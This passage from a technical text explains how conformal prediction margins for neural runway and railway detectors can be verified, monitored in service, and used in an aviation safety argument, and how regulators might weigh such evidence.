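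During verification, once the margin is fixed, a test on independent data can put an upper bound on its failure rate without conformal theory. If a test of 1,000 independent cases contains at most four failures, it shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Such a test is often easier to defend to an assessor than the conformal theorem, because it evaluates the margin that will be used instead of an average over calibration sets.

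A developer who calibrates exactly to the requirement will also probably fail the test. A margin with a true failure rate of 1% would produce about ten failures in 1,000 cases and would pass only about 3% of the time. Aiming for a failure rate of 0.3% raises the chance of passing to about 80%, but it requires larger boxes. A more accurate detector can meet this stricter target without making the boxes too large.

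**Surveillance.** Suppose an engineer calibrated a margin at α = 0.1 on 1,000 boxes, and the operator later labels 1,000 boxes from service. About 100 failures would be normal. An engineer who treats 10% as the exact failure rate might start an investigation above 115 failures, expecting false alarms in 5% of checks. But the margin also depends on which boxes happened to be in the calibration set. This extra variation raises the standard deviation of the failure count from 9.5 to 13.4, so false alarms would occur in about 12% of checks. A limit of about 122 would bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%.

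Such a check requires someone to label operating data, and it monitors only the boxes around detected objects. To monitor misses, the operator also has to store and label images in which the detector found nothing.

### A safety argument for a runway detector

A safety argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The example below uses the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues studied, which works in three stages. It crops the image to the runway, finds the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position. The numbers and the independent check are invented. For simplicity, the example assumes that the system calculates one position per approach, when the pilot decides whether to land.

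The top claim is that the aid displays a wrong position without a warning on at most three in 10,000 approaches made in daylight and clear weather at listed airports. Seven smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Enters through |
|---|---|---|
| The data resemble future approaches | Comparison of recorded flights with the listed airports, light and approach paths | Representative data |
| The detector finds the runway on 9,700 of 10,000 approaches, and an empty output triggers a warning | Detector test and software test | Recall |
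| When it finds the runway, the corrected box contains all of it in 99% of cases | Conformal margin, then an independent test | Coverage |
| It marks something else, such as a taxiway, on at most 50 approaches | Tests at airports with similar-looking surfaces | Precision |
| With a complete crop, the calculated position is right in 99.5% of cases | Tests of the second and third stages | Other components |
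| A comparison with satellite navigation and altitude catches 99% of wrong positions | Tests with deliberately wrong positions | Fallback |
| After a warning, the pilot can land by eye or climb away safely | Simulator trials and crew procedures | Fallback |

On the remaining 250 approaches, the detector outputs nothing. Of the 9,700 boxes on the runway, 97 cut part of it off, and each of these is assumed to lead to a wrong position. The later stages fail on about 48 of the 9,603 complete crops. Adding the 50 boxes on other surfaces gives 195 wrong positions, of which the check misses about two. The top claim holds, although a real argument would need a larger margin below the limit to allow for sampling error in each figure.

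The conformal error level affects one of these terms. The next table changes only the coverage and leaves everything else as it was.

| Coverage of detected runways | Wrong positions before the check | Displayed without warning | Approaches without a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,994 | 30 | 3,214 |
| 90% | 1,064 | 11 | 1,303 |
| 99% | 195 | 2 | 443 |
| 99.9% | 108 | 1 | 357 |

At 70%, the target in the runway study, the claim fails by a factor of ten, and the pilot gets no position on almost a third of approaches. Moving from 99% to 99.9% helps much less, because most of the remaining errors come from boxes on other surfaces and from the later stages. The increase could even do harm if the wider margins make the crop too large for the second stage to find the corners accurately.

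In this design, poor recall makes the aid less useful but not more dangerous, because an empty output triggers a warning. If the detector found the runway on only 8,000 approaches and output nothing on the other 1,950, there would be slightly fewer wrong positions and the safety claim would still hold, but the pilot would get no position on about one approach in five.

A railway system without a map of expected signals would instead treat the 250 empty outputs as stretches of line without a signal. All 250 would be failures without a warning, and the claim would fail at every level of coverage.

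The fallback needs as much evidence as the detector. To show with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 99% of wrong positions, the developer needs to test it on 299 wrong positions without a miss. These have to cover all the ways the system goes wrong. For example, a position calculated from a parallel taxiway may be too close to the true one for satellite navigation to distinguish them.

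### What an authority has accepted

The best-documented agreement between an authority and a company on a neural network for aircraft involves a simple function. Collins Aerospace trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function has level D, the second-lowest. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, its data and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved a document recording how this evidence could show compliance. The evidence listed in the paper does not include conformal prediction.

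The case is only a partial model for a detector, because Collins could presumably use the original algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of test inputs. No algorithm supplies the true position of every runway or pedestrian in an image, so people have to label the images, or engineers have to use simulation and show that it resembles reality.

The railway and runway studies were research experiments and not applications for approval, and Andéol and colleagues describe their first dataset as exploratory.

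### The case for conformal evidence and the objections

Supporters expect conformal methods to make approval easier. Zouzou and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, write that such guarantees can help satisfy regulators' requirements for AI in aerospace. *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026) predicts that regulatory acceptance will come faster if systems show only predictions that meet statistical guarantees and also have other safeguards.

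There are good practical reasons for this optimism. The method works on any detector, so a supplier can provide evidence without revealing the network's weights. Once the labelled images exist, the calculation takes very little computation. The result is also easier to check than most claims about a neural network, because an assessor with the list of calibration errors can sort them in a spreadsheet, count to the required rank and confirm the margin.

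The audit confirms the arithmetic, but the assessor still has to establish that the listed images came from the right conditions, that none of them influenced training and that nobody removed inconvenient cases. The assessor cannot rule out an influence on training if the supplier keeps the training records secret. So although the method works with any model, the assessor still has to inspect how the developer built this one.

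An assessor can also object that nobody can verify exchangeability before the system enters service. Supporters can fairly reply that every test result depends on a similar assumption, and that the theorem at least makes it explicit. This reply is weaker for a camera on a moving train, because successive frames are related. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees will have to be adapted to streams of data before such components can be deployed.

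A harder objection is that, by the definition of learning assurance, the developer should find and correct errors in the learning process, while a margin only compensates for them. If a detector cuts off the far end of every runway because of a labelling mistake in its training data, calibration will produce a wider margin and a valid guarantee, but the mistake will stay in the training set. The developer can use the largest calibration errors to look for such mistakes, though the corrected detector then needs a fresh calibration set.
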